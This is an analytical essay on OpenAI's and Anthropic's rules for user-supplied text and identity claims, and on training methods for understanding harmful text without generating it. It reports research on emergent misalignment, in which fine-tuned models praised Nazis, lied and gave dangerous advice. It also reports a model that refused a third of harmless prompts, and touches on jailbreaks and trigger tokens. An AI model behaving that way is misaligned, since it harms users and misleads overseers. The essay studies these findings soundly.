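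## OpenAI's rules for text the user supplies, and claims of identity

Unlike a guard model, which only judges messages, an assistant has to write them, often by reworking text the user has pasted in. OpenAI's Model Spec allows the assistant to copy out a phone number that the user supplied but forbids it from finding the same number for someone who asks.

### Three tiers and one exception

The version of October 2025 sorts content that the assistant shouldn't generate into three tiers.

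| Tier | What it covers | When the assistant may write it |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Sexual content involving minors | Never, even if the user supplied the text |
| Restricted | Includes instructions for dangerous activities and sensitive personal data | Only when it transforms text the user supplied |
| Sensitive | Includes erotica and extreme gore | In suitable settings, such as medicine, history or news, or when it transforms text the user supplied |

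Transforming a text includes translating, summarizing, sorting or reformatting it, and correcting its grammar. The assistant must work from what the user provided and add nothing disallowed. It may alphabetize a list of addresses but may not look up missing ones. It also may not fix errors in instructions meant for something harmful. The user must include the text itself, not just a title or link.

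OpenAI makes no exception for a good cause when content is restricted. A historian can't get dangerous instructions from the assistant by explaining the research, but can have it summarize a document already in the archive. The rules for sensitive content are more flexible. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for extremist propaganda and an explanation of why it is harmful. The approved answer labels the quotation as propaganda and explains what is wrong with it. An answer that quotes the same words and adds only that they were common in the 1930s breaks the rule.

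Under the Spec, the assistant should also treat quoted text, such as a message the user pastes in from someone else, as information rather than as instructions. If the user pastes something without quotation marks, the assistant should try to work out where the pasted part starts and ends. So if a woman pastes in a harasser's message that includes "Tell her to unblock me", the assistant should treat that line as his demand, not her request.

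OpenAI has revised the guide several times since. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list no change to the tiers or the exception in the December 2025 and August 2026 updates, though both included unspecified small edits. The December update added principles for users aged 13 to 17. A larger revision on October 29, 2026 reorganized the guidance around five values, including harm minimization and faithfulness to human intent, according to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*.

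Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and found them similar in philosophy and practice, with fundamentally the same order in which instructions override each other. In explaining its root-level rules, which no user or business customer can override, OpenAI now puts more emphasis on preventing the exposure of private information. Some of the 2025 wording may be out of date, but the general approach still seems current.

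The Spec is also a target for model behavior, and OpenAI usually aims to keep it up to three months ahead of how its models currently behave, according to *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026).

### When the user already has the text

OpenAI justifies the exception by saying that transforming a text the user already has adds very little risk, especially since ordinary software can also translate, reformat and check spelling. The exception also has legitimate uses, such as content moderation, where somebody has to classify unpleasant material.

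That is a good reason when the main danger is that the user will read the text, but a weaker one when the danger is what the user does with it or who reads it next.

In one of OpenAI's examples, a user uploads an alumni directory as a PDF and asks for a spreadsheet with only names, class years and phone numbers. OpenAI considers it a mistake for the assistant to refuse. If the directory lists 5,000 people, a scammer could load the spreadsheet straight into software that texts all of them. Without the spreadsheet, a scammer might not bother, because copying the entries by hand, at 20 seconds each, would take about 28 hours.

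But OpenAI is right about this case, mainly because other tools exist. A free PDF converter could do most of the task in a minute, so a refusal would barely slow the scammer down, and it would annoy everyone organizing a reunion.

Suppose a man has two years of private messages from his former girlfriend and asks for a summary of everything embarrassing in them. He already has the messages, but finding the worst passages himself might take days, and a converter won't do it for him. The summary would also be short enough to send to her employer. In terms of contextual integrity, the assistant has only returned information to the man who supplied it, so nobody new has received it yet. The harmful flow would occur if he sent the summary to someone else, which the assistant wouldn't see.

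OpenAI has a partial answer. The exception doesn't override its other rules, so the assistant should refuse if the man announces an illegal plan. In other cases, OpenAI relies largely on measures outside the model, such as monitoring and acting on reports, because the model often lacks the context to judge. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) warn that people who break the rules may lose access. That could deter him, but it wouldn't help his former girlfriend once her employer had read the summary.

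It would be better to ask how much a transformation adds to what the user could easily do anyway, and what the people in the text could lose. The spreadsheet adds little and most alumni would lose little from it, whereas the summary adds a lot and the woman could lose her job. The assistant can see this without knowing who the man is, because he asked for "everything embarrassing".

### Four requests

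The rules are easiest to apply to a lab report. If Elena Marsh pastes in her genetic test and asks for a summary, the private facts are about her and she supplied them. The assistant doesn't have to check that she is Elena, because OpenAI tells it to assume users have the right to share what they provide. It can also explain what 44 repeats mean, which isn't in the report. The exception for user-supplied text forbids adding disallowed content, but general medical information is allowed.

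The directory request is fine too, for the reasons above. The assistant should refuse to give a named person's private number, even if the number is somewhere online. Context still matters, since OpenAI wants the assistant to give out the office number of the mayor of Toronto but not her personal cell number. In that example, the assistant offers to help the user reach the mayor through official channels if the user explains why, but it would not give out the cell number whatever the explanation.

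These two rules can lead the assistant to give a user information it has just refused him. Suppose a man asks for Priya Nair's number and the assistant declines. He then uploads a directory that includes her and asks the assistant to extract the numbers, which it does. Priya may get the same unwanted call that the refusal was supposed to prevent. I doubt that this is a flaw, because he already had the directory, and refusing to extract the numbers would protect her only from people unwilling to look through it themselves.

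The police statement is the hardest of the four. The woman whose uncle started coming into her room when she was twelve has written a statement to report him, and she asks the assistant to correct the spelling and grammar. Because she was a child at the time, the transformation exception doesn't apply. But OpenAI lets the assistant discuss such abuse in factual, non-graphic terms, including in personal accounts of harm, so it can correct a sentence such as "He abused me in my bedroom, usually on Sundays, when my parents were out."

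The police need more than that, because the charges the uncle can face may depend on exactly what he did. The rule doesn't define "graphic", so a plain sentence containing an anatomical term might or might not count. A cautious model might correct the date and the address but refuse to edit the paragraph that matters most.

The outcome depends on the woman's age at the time. If her uncle had assaulted her when she was 19, even a graphic statement would fall into the sensitive tier, and the assistant could correct it under the transformation exception. OpenAI's reason for the exception is that the user already has the text, which is just as true of a woman who was assaulted at twelve. Presumably OpenAI thinks this matters less than avoiding polishing abusive writing for offenders and keeping a ban without gaps, which is easier to enforce. Those are strong reasons to refuse almost any other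 text the ban covers, but they are weak reasons to refuse a police statement.

The assistant could still do most of what she asked. It could correct the non-graphic sentences directly and describe corrections to the graphic ones without repeating them, for example by telling her that "their" should be "there" in the second line of paragraph four. If the text read as erotica, the assistant could refuse altogether.

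The ban on additions also suits this task. If the assistant changed her "I think it was the summer of 2003" to "It was the summer of 2003", it would change her evidence. It should probably also tell her that the police don't expect perfect grammar, and that a trained officer can help her give her statement.

### Choosing a reply for everyone who might be asking

OpenAI's rules depend heavily on where a text came from, while Anthropic's constitution for Claude offers a more general method. Claude usually can't verify who it is talking to, so Anthropic suggests imagining everyone who might plausibly send a given message and choosing the reply that would be the best policy for all of them. Some requests are so dangerous that Claude should decline even if only one sender in a million would misuse the answer. Claude can answer others even if most senders have bad intentions, because the answers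 could do little harm or would greatly benefit everyone else.

A classifier that can't see who is speaking has to judge a text by the average over everyone who might send it, and the same is true of an assistant. But an assistant has more freedom, because it can look for a reply that helps the honest senders and is nearly useless to the others.

For the first three requests, this method probably gives the same answers as OpenAI's rules. Most people who want a directory as a spreadsheet are organizing something. Some people who ask for one named woman's private number are her old friends, but others are men she is avoiding. Her friends usually have another way to reach her.

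OpenAI's and Anthropic's methods may differ on the police statement. A text with dates, an address and a request to fix the spelling is very likely a real statement, so the policy for everyone who sends one should be to help. Like OpenAI, Anthropic absolutely forbids its model to generate child sexual abuse material, but it reserves absolute bans for flagrant cases and leaves uncertain ones to Claude's judgment. Claude therefore seems to have more room than an OpenAI model to help with a detailed statement.

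The drawback is that nobody can look up the answer in advance. OpenAI argues that specific rules make models treat similar requests more consistently and let the public tell a mistake from a policy. Mowshowitz also contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's emphasis on character, and thinks the October revision widened the difference. A woman deciding whether to paste in an account of the worst thing that ever happened to her has good reason to want predictability, and she can at least learn from the Spec beforehand that the model may refuse graphic passages.

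### When a claim should change the answer

One objection to any norm that depends on the speaker is that assistants rarely know who the speaker is. They mostly know only what the speaker claims, and people can lie.

OpenAI's rules forbid the assistant to tailor political messages to a specific person or group. In one of its examples, a 41-year-old father of two daughters says he is leaning towards Candidate X and asks the assistant to change his mind. OpenAI wants the assistant to give him general arguments for the other candidate, even though he is asking to be persuaded and it is hard to see how he could be a victim of manipulation. If the assistant tailored its arguments to him, anyone could get around the rule by pretending to be the person they wanted to manipulate.

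This doesn't mean that assistants should ignore every claim. Whether a claim should count depends on what a false one would cost and what it would cost to doubt a true one. Let *p* be the share of people making the claim who are telling the truth, *H* the average harm from giving the answer to someone who is lying, and *B* the loss to an honest person who doesn't get it. Helping is better when

p × B > (1 − p) × H, which is the same as p > H ÷ (H + B)

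The costs in this table are invented, and only their ratios matter.

| Claim and request | Harm if false | Cost of doubting if true | Share of claims that must be true |
|---|---|---|---|
| "This lab report is mine", for a summary | 1 | 20 | 5% |
| "This happened to me", for spelling corrections to a non-graphic statement | 1 | 50 | 2% |
| "I'm the voter", for arguments tailored to him | 10 | 1 | 91% |
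| "I'm her brother", for a woman's private number | 200 | 5 | 98% |
| "I'm a virologist", for ways to make a virus more dangerous | 1,000,000 | 100 | 99.99% |

In the first two rows, the assistant should help almost regardless of whether it believes the claim. In the last row, nothing a person can type would be convincing enough to justify helping. The father in OpenAI's example loses little if he gets only the general arguments, but if the assistant wrote tailored pitches, a campaign posing as him could collect one for every kind of voter. A claim should change the answer only when the share of honest people among those asking is too low to justify helping without the claim but high enough with it.

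A claim of identity is weaker evidence when more people make it falsely. Suppose 100 people ask for prescribing advice that an assistant gives only to clinicians, and 40 of them are clinicians. Half of the clinicians mention their job, and one in 20 of the others falsely claims to be a clinician. That makes 20 true claims and 3 false ones, so 87 percent are true. If half of the others start making the claim, there are 30 false ones and only 40 percent are true. Clinicians also make up 40 percent of everyone who asked, so the claim no longer helps identify them. A published rule that rewards a particular claim will tend to make false claims more common.

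Anthropic takes a similar view of medical roles. Claude may give more latitude to a user who asks about maximum doses when it has good evidence that the user is a doctor, but it should still allow for people posing as doctors.

An assistant can also change its answer so that a liar gains less from it. In another of OpenAI's examples, a user who says they run a small shop asks which shoplifting methods to look out for. The approved reply lists common methods without explaining how to carry them out. OpenAI concedes that a thief might misuse even this, and regards that as misuse by a human, not misbehavior by the model. If leaving out the instructions reduced the harm of answering a thief from 10 to 1, and the harm of doubting a real shopkeeper were 5, the share of claims that must be true for answering to be the less harmful choice would fall from 67 to 17 percent.

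Allowing only non-graphic accounts of abuse similarly makes it less useful to lie about one's identity, but some honest people, such as a woman preparing a police statement, need the graphic details that make the text risky.

The claims so far have all been attempts to get more help, but people have less reason to lie when a claim counts against them. OpenAI wants the assistant to calculate the volume of a "spherical bomb" for a user who only asks for that, since this is ordinary geometry. It wants the assistant to refuse if the user adds that he wants to buy enough explosives to build the bomb. OpenAI's stated reason is that helping would implicitly endorse the plan. The user's statement is also fairly good evidence of harmful intent, since few harmless people say this unless they are joking.

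When a user's intent is unclear and nothing else forbids the answer, the assistant should typically assume good intent. It should never ask about intent in order to decide whether to refuse. This seems wise, because a liar can answer as easily as anyone else, and an honest user may feel accused. The rule still allows questions that help the user, such as whether she is safe.

Past conversations can make a claim more credible. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the October 2026 revision has a new subsection on how conversations and memories should inform a model's understanding of what people intend. If Elena has been asking about Huntington's disease since the spring, her claim to the lab report is more convincing than a one-sentence claim from a new user. Mowshowitz notes that models should avoid generalizing too far from such context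 or using it to override the details of a request. They also should not treat a missing history as suspicious, because many people switch memory off to protect their privacy.

### How models respond to stated identities

Models weigh claims less neatly than this, and some respond to facts about the user that have nothing to do with the request. In *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans*, Li, Chen and Saphra (2024) gave GPT-3.5 the same requests from invented users with different short biographies. The model was more likely to refuse requests for censored or illegal information from users it took to be young, female or Asian American. It also tended to refuse to argue for political positions that the user would probably dislike, and its refusal rate varied with the football team the user supported.

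None of these facts makes a request much safer or more dangerous, so a sensible policy would ignore them. GPT-3.5 is now very old, and current models may behave differently. But identity also affected the somewhat newer models that Kim and colleagues tested with jokes, which suggests that the problem persisted after GPT-3.5.

Models can also give too little weight to a relevant fact, as LLaMA 2 did when a prompt stated that the person using a slur belonged to the group it names. A fair test of identity claims should therefore include facts that ought to change the answer and facts that ought not to. A model that gives a self-described nurse more help with drug doses may be using good judgment, but if it also gives her more help with locks, it is giving weight to her profession where it is irrelevant.

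### Estimating age and checking credentials

A company can collect its own evidence instead of relying on users' claims, as OpenAI does with age. In *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025), OpenAI announced that it was starting to roll out a model that predicts whether an account belongs to a minor. If the system isn't confident, the user gets the version for under-18s, and adults can verify their age to leave it.

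By August 2026, this had become a separate product. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), users go into the teen version if the system estimates that they are under 18 or if they say that they are 13 to 17. OpenAI accepts a user's claim to be a teenager without proof, but an adult whom the system has misjudged has to prove their age. That makes sense because many 15-year-olds would like fewer restrictions and so have a reason to say they are adults, while few adults would pretend to be 15.

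Mistakes are still common when most users are adults. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 users are minors, and that a system recognizes 90 percent of them but mistakes 5 percent of the adults for minors. It puts 90 minors and 45 adults into the teen version, so a third of that version's users are adults. It also leaves 10 minors in the adult version. Most of those 45 adults are affected little. An adult survivor may be affected more, since the teen version has extra safeguards for graphic content, and more still if she doesn't want to show an AI company her passport to prove her age.

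Anthropic's constitution has a different emphasis. Claude should lean towards age-appropriate replies when there are signs that a user is a minor, but it shouldn't make assumptions about the user's age from inconclusive evidence. OpenAI's default protects more teenagers but also inconveniences more adults.

Knowing a user's age also doesn't show whether a lab report is hers, or whether she is asking about her own uncle or a friend's.

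For some dangerous work, OpenAI checks who is asking. OpenAI's *Changelog* describes Daybreak, which has offered two levels of access since August 2026 to approved people who defend computer systems. They can use it to find and fix security flaws when the owner has explicitly authorized the work. In November, OpenAI added GPT-6 Cyber, a model for investigating flaws and reproducing them in an authorized test environment, and told developers to see the Daybreak setup before using the model.

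Verification helps because it is easy to falsely claim to be a security researcher, and believing a false claim could lead to serious harm. Requiring authorization for the work also matters because a real expert can still attack a system without permission. But students, hobbyists and researchers without a well-known employer may find it harder to get approval, even if their purpose is harmless.

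Verified access works best for claims about a person's job, because employers and professional bodies already keep records of who does what. No one certifies that a person was abused as a child, and a company that demanded proof would drive away many of the people it wanted to help.

A police force could vouch for people instead, by running its own assistant for witnesses preparing statements. OpenAI has some reason to make that possible, since its November 2026 announcement, *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*, includes support for investigators, who often depend on such statements. But in the 2025 Spec the ban on sexual content involving minors is a root-level rule, so a police force that built its assistant on an OpenAI model couldn't lift it. The assistant would have to treat the woman's statement like the same text from a stranger, even if a detective had just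 checked her name.

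## Training a model to read harmful text without writing it

An assistant that helps a woman with a police statement has to understand a graphic account of abuse, but its developers don't want it to write such accounts for offenders. The usual way of training language models makes it hard to teach a model to understand these accounts without also teaching it to write them.

During pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, a model processes huge amounts of text and estimates the probability of every possible next token at each point. If it gives the actual next token probability *p*, the loss (the penalty that training tries to reduce) is −log *p*. Reducing the loss makes that token more likely next time, so training on a page of threats makes the model better at writing threats.

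Developers usually respond by filtering out such pages. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes automated filters that remove "not safe for work" material and sensitive personal information from all the pretraining data. But a model that has rarely seen abuse tends to be worse at recognizing it. For *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025), Li, Chen and colleagues trained copies of OLMo-1B, a small open model, on the same clean web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, a forum known for abusive posts. As the share of 4chan text rose from 0 to 25 percent, the models got better at detecting toxic text but also wrote more of it.

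Li and colleagues then steered the models away from toxicity by adjusting the models' internal activations as they generated text. This worked best on models trained on a moderate amount of 4chan text. But steering has to be applied every time the model runs, and anyone with a copy of the model can run it without steering.

Chat fine-tuning, which turns a pretrained model into an assistant, already includes a partial solution. Developers usually calculate the loss only on the assistant's messages and treat the user's messages as context. A user's threat then affects how the model learns to reply, but training doesn't directly make the model more likely to write the threat. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) reports that giving users' messages a low to moderate weight in the loss produces better models. That may be sensible for ordinary questions, but any weight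 above zero on a threat trains the model to write it.

Web pages don't come divided into users and assistants, so pretraining needs another way to decide which words to leave out of the loss.

### Three losses for the same word

Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, propose a method called SLUNG, short for "Selective Loss to Understand but Not Generate". A classifier first labels each token *xᵢ* as high-risk (*lᵢ* = 1) or low-risk (*lᵢ* = 0). Training then minimizes

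loss = −Σᵢ [ lᵢ × f(xᵢ) + (1 − lᵢ) × log p(xᵢ) ]

Here p(xᵢ) is the probability the model gives the token, based on everything before it. Low-risk tokens get the usual loss, while high-risk tokens get one of two versions. The masked version sets f to 0, so these tokens add nothing to the loss. The unlikelihood version sets f to log(1 − p), so the loss grows as the model becomes more likely to write the token.

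| Probability of a high-risk token | Usual loss | Masked | Unlikelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.61 | 0 | 0.22 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0 | 2.30 |

Training changes a token's score, which the model converts into a probability, p. The usual loss raises the score in proportion to 1 − p, and the unlikelihood loss lowers it in proportion to p. When p is 0.2, these changes are proportional to 0.8 and 0.2, and when p is 0.9, they are proportional to 0.1 and 0.9. The unlikelihood loss therefore acts mainly on tokens that the model is likely to write. *IF-GUIDE* (2025) describes a different penalty, which reverses the usual loss for toxic tokens. It lowers the score in proportion to 1 − p, so it acts most strongly on tokens that the model hardly ever writes.

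High-risk tokens stay visible to the model in both versions of SLUNG. Suppose a post quotes an insult and continues, "She blocked him and told her manager." The model isn't rewarded for predicting the insult, but it can predict "blocked" better if it has recognized the insult. Training on the sentence after the insult therefore improves how the model represents the insult.

### What the models learned from Reddit

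Wang and colleagues trained OLMo 1B for about 4 billion more tokens, starting near the end of its pretraining. They replaced some of the original text with about 212 million tokens from Reddit documents that had failed a toxicity filter. A classifier gave each Reddit sentence a score between 0 and 1. Sentences containing 97 million of these tokens scored below 0.0001, so nearly half of the text the filter would have removed was apparently harmless.

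The masked version left out every sentence that scored higher than that. The unlikelihood version penalized only the sentences above 0.99, which contained 34 million tokens, because penalizing those between the two cutoffs made the model slightly worse. It trained on the 81 million tokens between the cutoffs in the usual way, so the two versions differed in more than their loss.

To test what the models wrote, the researchers had them continue 2,000 prompts and scored the results with Perspective API. To test what the models understood, they used linear probes to tell toxic comments from harmless ones in CivilComments, a collection of public comments. Linear probes are simple classifiers that work from a model's internal activations.

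Training on all the Reddit text in the usual way produced clearly the most toxic writing. The original model wrote the least toxic text but was worst at recognizing toxicity, and training it on only the harmless Reddit sentences didn't help. Models trained with either version of SLUNG recognized toxicity better than even the model trained on everything, and their writing was much less toxic.

The paper's summary says that SLUNG improves understanding without increasing toxic output. This is slightly overstated, because the original model still had the lowest toxicity. In shorter runs on 20 to 320 million toxic tokens, toxicity also rose somewhat with the number of toxic tokens under masking, though much less than under usual training. The advantage over usual training persisted after a short round of instruction tuning. Wang and colleagues left resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to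 get around a model's safeguards) for later work.

A successful probe also shows only that the model contains the information. The model might not use it to give a survivor a better answer.

The unlikelihood loss made the model worse than masking did at predicting harmless Reddit posts. Perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, was 17.91 with the unlikelihood loss, about 4.5 percent higher than the 17.14 with masking. On general web text, the two methods performed about the same. Wang and colleagues suggest that the penalty also pushed the model away from harmless writing that resembles toxic posts. Such writing could include survivors' accounts.

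### Facts without names

In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo 1B on facts about invented authors and labeled only the authors' names as high-risk. They then asked the model questions such as what an author was best known for.

| Training | Answers containing an author's name | Fully correct | Partly correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 3.5% | 15.5% |
| Usual loss | 34.3% | 28.2% | 51.4% |
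| Masked | 4.1% | 20.8% | 44.0% |
| Unlikelihood | 1.5% | 22.3% | 43.6% |

The models trained with SLUNG gave far more correct answers than the original model, though fewer than the one trained with the usual loss. They mostly avoided the name by writing "she" or "he" or by leaving out the subject. Masking worked surprisingly well, given that it never penalizes a name. This is likely because the probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to 1, so when training makes "She" more likely at the start of an answer, names become less likely there.

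The experiment was meant as a stand-in for copyrighted text, and it would be a poor guide to privacy because the questions named the authors and the models supplied the facts. If Elena Marsh's medical record were in the training data with only her name masked, a stranger who asked what illness Elena Marsh has might still learn that "she has Huntington's disease". Masking the diagnosis would make more sense, but it would apply to every recipient, whereas the contextual integrity training that Lan and colleagues tried rewards a model for sharing information with the right recipient.

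### A survivor's conversation

Suppose a developer trains a model on a good conversation with the woman whose uncle abused her. The table compares masked SLUNG, using labels from a toxicity classifier, with labeling by role alone.

| Part of the conversation | Labels based on content | Labels based on role |
|---|---|---|
| She describes what her uncle did | Probably high-risk, so masked | Masked |
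| She says that she still feels guilty and asks why | Low-risk, so the model learns to write it | Masked |
| The assistant says that her uncle abused her and that it was his fault | Possibly high-risk, so masked | The model learns to write it |
| The assistant says that many survivors feel guilty, and asks whether she has someone to talk to | Low-risk, so the model learns to write it | The model learns to write it |

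The third row is the most worrying. With content labels, the model could miss the part of the reply she may most need to hear. The unlikelihood loss would be worse, because it would train the model not to describe abuse as abuse.

Wang and colleagues' classifier doesn't take the speaker into account, so it gives "Nobody will believe you" the same label whether an abuser writes it as a threat or a survivor quotes it. SLUNG alone therefore doesn't teach a model who may say what. The model could still learn some of this from replies in its training data. If one document shows friends laughing at a reclaimed slur and another shows people objecting when an outsider uses it, the model needs to tell the two uses apart to predict the replies.

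The formula works with any labels, including labels based on role. Ordinary chat fine-tuning is the special case that labels every user token high-risk and masks it. *Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) instead scores each token by comparing a model trained on harmful examples with one trained on useful examples.

Training with role labels should probably use masking instead of the unlikelihood loss. When the assistant helps the woman with her police statement, it may need to write her own words, such as "He told me nobody would believe me". Penalizing that sentence in her messages could make the model less able to write it in the statement.

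Labeling text by role alone isn't enough either. If the assistant had replied, "You could have told someone sooner", a toxicity classifier would probably pass the sentence, and both kinds of label would train the model to write it, so somebody still has to choose good replies. The model can also learn different things from the same reply, depending on what the user asked for and why.

Masking by role also doesn't confine the effects of training to one role. Nguyen (2026), in *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn*, gave models an unfinished message in which a user flips a coin to choose between a harmless task and a harmful one, and had them predict how the coin landed. Pretrained models mostly treated the coin as fair, but the chat version of Qwen 2.5 14B gave a probability of about 83 percent to the outcome that led to the harmless task.

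Nguyen also tested versions of Llama 3.1 8B that other researchers had fine-tuned to give dangerous advice about sports or money. Although the loss covered only the assistant's messages, this fine-tuning also shifted the models' predictions of the user's coin slightly towards the harmful task.

The closest thing to role labels in pretraining is the method in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026), which keeps harmful documents in the data and inserts short first-person comments into them. Another model writes the comments according to a set of values, and a special token before each one marks it as the assistant's. Later training teaches the chat assistant to answer in the same voice. About 10 percent of documents receive a comment, and half of these by volume are harmless, so that the assistant's voice doesn't appear only next to harmful text.

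Their largest model, with 3 billion parameters, chose the risky option in unfamiliar moral dilemmas about 18 percentage points less often than an ordinary model. It was also harder to jailbreak than the ordinary model or a model trained with the loss masked across every harmful document. Masking an entire document leaves the model no words after the harmful ones to learn from, so it amounts to filtering the document out.

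Minder and colleagues also tried something closer to SLUNG, training a smaller model to predict the comments but not the harmful documents around them. It followed the chosen values about as well as an ordinary model and resisted jailbreaks only slightly better. The full method, which also trains the model to predict the harmful documents, did better on both. Wang and colleagues measured toxic writing instead, so the two findings don't conflict, but this one suggests that leaving out the loss on harmful text can make the training less effective.

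### Filters that keep discussions of harm

A more careful filter could remove some harmful text without removing discussion of it. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025) sorts web pages into three groups. "Toxic" pages promote harm, "topical" pages discuss it, and "safe" pages are unrelated to it. For example, a news report about a terrorist attack is topical, while a page that praises the attackers is toxic. In three large web collections, topical pages made up 3.4 to 10.6 percent and toxic pages 2.1 to 4.1 percent, so a filter that removed both would often remove more discussion than harmful text.

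On 491 pages with expert labels, their prompt for GPT-4 Omni identified toxic pages with a precision of 0.87 and a recall of 0.79, compared with 0.80 and 0.51 for Perspective API. For hate and violence, the prompt's precision fell to 0.73 and its recall to 0.61, largely because of pages that only report hateful statements. This is the same confusion between use and mention, but here the writer never learns of the error because the page is left out of the training data.

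Mendu and colleagues also trained HarmFormer, a small classifier that needs little enough compute to run on huge collections. Its precision for hate and violence was only 0.59, measured against labels from the GPT-4 prompt rather than from people. Their categories also leave out a woman's description of her own rape, which fits neither topical sexual content, which includes health resources and education about consent, nor toxic content, which includes pages that normalize non-consensual acts.

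*What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) reports that harm filters consistently remove mentions of women at a higher rate than mentions of men, possibly in part because the filters remove accounts of abuse and harassment.

The harm labels can be very inaccurate. Minder and colleagues used a classifier from *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) and had Claude Opus 4.6 recheck 975 documents that it had rated as severely harmful. Claude agreed with the rating for 2.7 percent of them and considered 61 percent harmless, including source code and safety data sheets. Such mistakes matter less in Minder and colleagues' method, which only adds an unnecessary comment to a mislabelled document. A filter would remove the document, and an unlikelihood loss would train the model against it.

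### Tagging harmful text

Maini and colleagues used their own classifier to tag harmful passages instead of removing them. They inserted a special token at random points in each harmful passage, at a rate of 5 percent of its length, so that the model would associate the token with harmful text. When the model writes, a program compares several possible continuations and discards the half most likely to lead to the token.

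They combined tagging with other changes to the data. The table shows how often models complied with harmful requests after further fine-tuning on harmless math problems, which tends to weaken safety training.

| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
| Adding harmful text rewritten as explanations | 33.6% |
| Adding examples of refusals | 25.1% |
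| Adding lessons on why such requests are harmful | 20.0% |
| Adding tags | About 8% |

Training on only the safest text made the model less safe, which is good evidence against relying on filtering alone. When the researchers introduced the tag only during fine-tuning, about 30 percent of harmful requests succeeded. They attribute the difference to timing, but that model had ordinary pretraining, so it probably also lacked the rewritten text and the lessons. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) supports early intervention more directly, showing benefits from starting at the beginning of pretraining or a fifth of the way through.

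The resulting model may also be too cautious. Maini and colleagues found no increase in needless refusals, but in Minder and colleagues' tests it refused 33.2 percent of harmless prompts. The rate fell to 17.3 percent when they replaced its fine-tuning with their own, so pretraining wasn't the main cause.

A tag for harmful content has the same problem as SLUNG's labels, because it would mark both a survivor's account and an abuser's boast. A developer could instead tag the situation in which a text is acceptable. O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) tested something similar in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*. Near the end of pretraining, they taught a 120-billion-parameter model that a new token marks a special setting where AI systems may misbehave. They then fine-tuned the model on dangerous advice with that token in the prompt, and tested it without the token.

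The model gave dangerous advice in 21 percent of its answers, compared with 49 percent for a model without the earlier lessons. But prompts that resembled the special setting brought back some of the bad behavior even without the token, and the results didn't reliably hold for smaller and larger models. An ordinary written instruction during fine-tuning worked better overall. A tag that meant "only a user may write this" could fail in the same way as the token.

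### Text that a model shouldn't learn from

Masking can also prevent a model from learning the masked content, which seems to conflict with SLUNG. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. They trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters, either masking the loss on medical words or replacing those words with a blank token. The models trained this way scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions.

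The results are compatible because a model learns from a masked word only what helps it predict later words it is trained on. Wang and colleagues masked the authors' names and trained on the facts, while Rathi and Radford masked the facts, though their model still learned some medical knowledge. An attacker needed about four times as much medical text to restore the model's medical knowledge after replacement as after masking, so replacement is safer when a model shouldn't understand the text at all.

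Penalizing text on one subject can also make a model worse at related subjects. In *DETER* (2026), training that actively suppressed medical text also made models worse at biology. Restricting the penalty to medical words reduced this side effect but made the medical knowledge easier to restore.

Removing knowledge didn't stop Rathi and Radford's models from learning to refuse. A model trained on text with medical words replaced refused medical questions about twice as often as an unfiltered model after the same refusal training, and still answered other questions. Rathi and Radford suspect the model only had to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. That wouldn't work for toxicity, because most words in abusive posts also appear in harmless ones.

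*Deep Ignorance* (2025) similarly distinguishes knowledge from tendencies. It suggests that filtering training data can keep a model from learning how to make a biological weapon, which requires precise information, but not from being abusive, which doesn't. Weapons instructions are therefore good candidates for removal, while survivors' accounts are more useful as context for the replies that follow them.

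Elena's case requires a different approach from either. The information that needs protecting is the link between her name and her test result of 44 repeats. If a developer removed medical text to protect patients, her assistant couldn't explain what that result means.

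## Identical training answers given for different reasons

Masking controls which words a model learns from. The request before an answer also affects what the model learns, even when the answer is identical.

The best-known example is *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan and colleagues, 2025). The researchers fine-tuned several chat models on about 6,000 programming requests, each paired with code that contained a security flaw. The users hadn't asked for flaws, and the assistant didn't mention them. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025) reports that the resulting misalignment was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

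The researchers then asked the models eight open questions unrelated to code, including how to make a quick buck and what the model would wish for. The models praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice, as Dubiński, Betley and colleagues recount in *Conditional misalignment* (2026). This is called emergent misalignment, because training on one narrow kind of bad behavior makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20 percent of the time, and 65 percent when the questions resembled the coding tasks.

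One control paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that users explicitly asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security course. Neither made the models broadly misaligned.

Dubiński and colleagues repeated the comparison with GPT-4.1. GPT-4o rated each answer from 0 to 100 for how well it fitted human values, and the researchers counted scores below 30 as misaligned. They also asked the same questions with classroom wording, beginning with "I'm preparing materials for my class" and stating the purpose was legitimate.

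| Training requests | Misaligned answers to plain questions | Misaligned answers with classroom wording |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, first run | 57.7% | 64.1% |
| Educational, first run | 0.2% | 8.0% |
| Ordinary, second run | 35.8% | 43.9% |
| Educational, second run | 0.6% | 7.3% |

The rate for ordinary requests differs by 22 points between the two runs, which used mostly the same training data, so the exact percentages mean little. The gap between ordinary and educational requests is much larger than 22 points.

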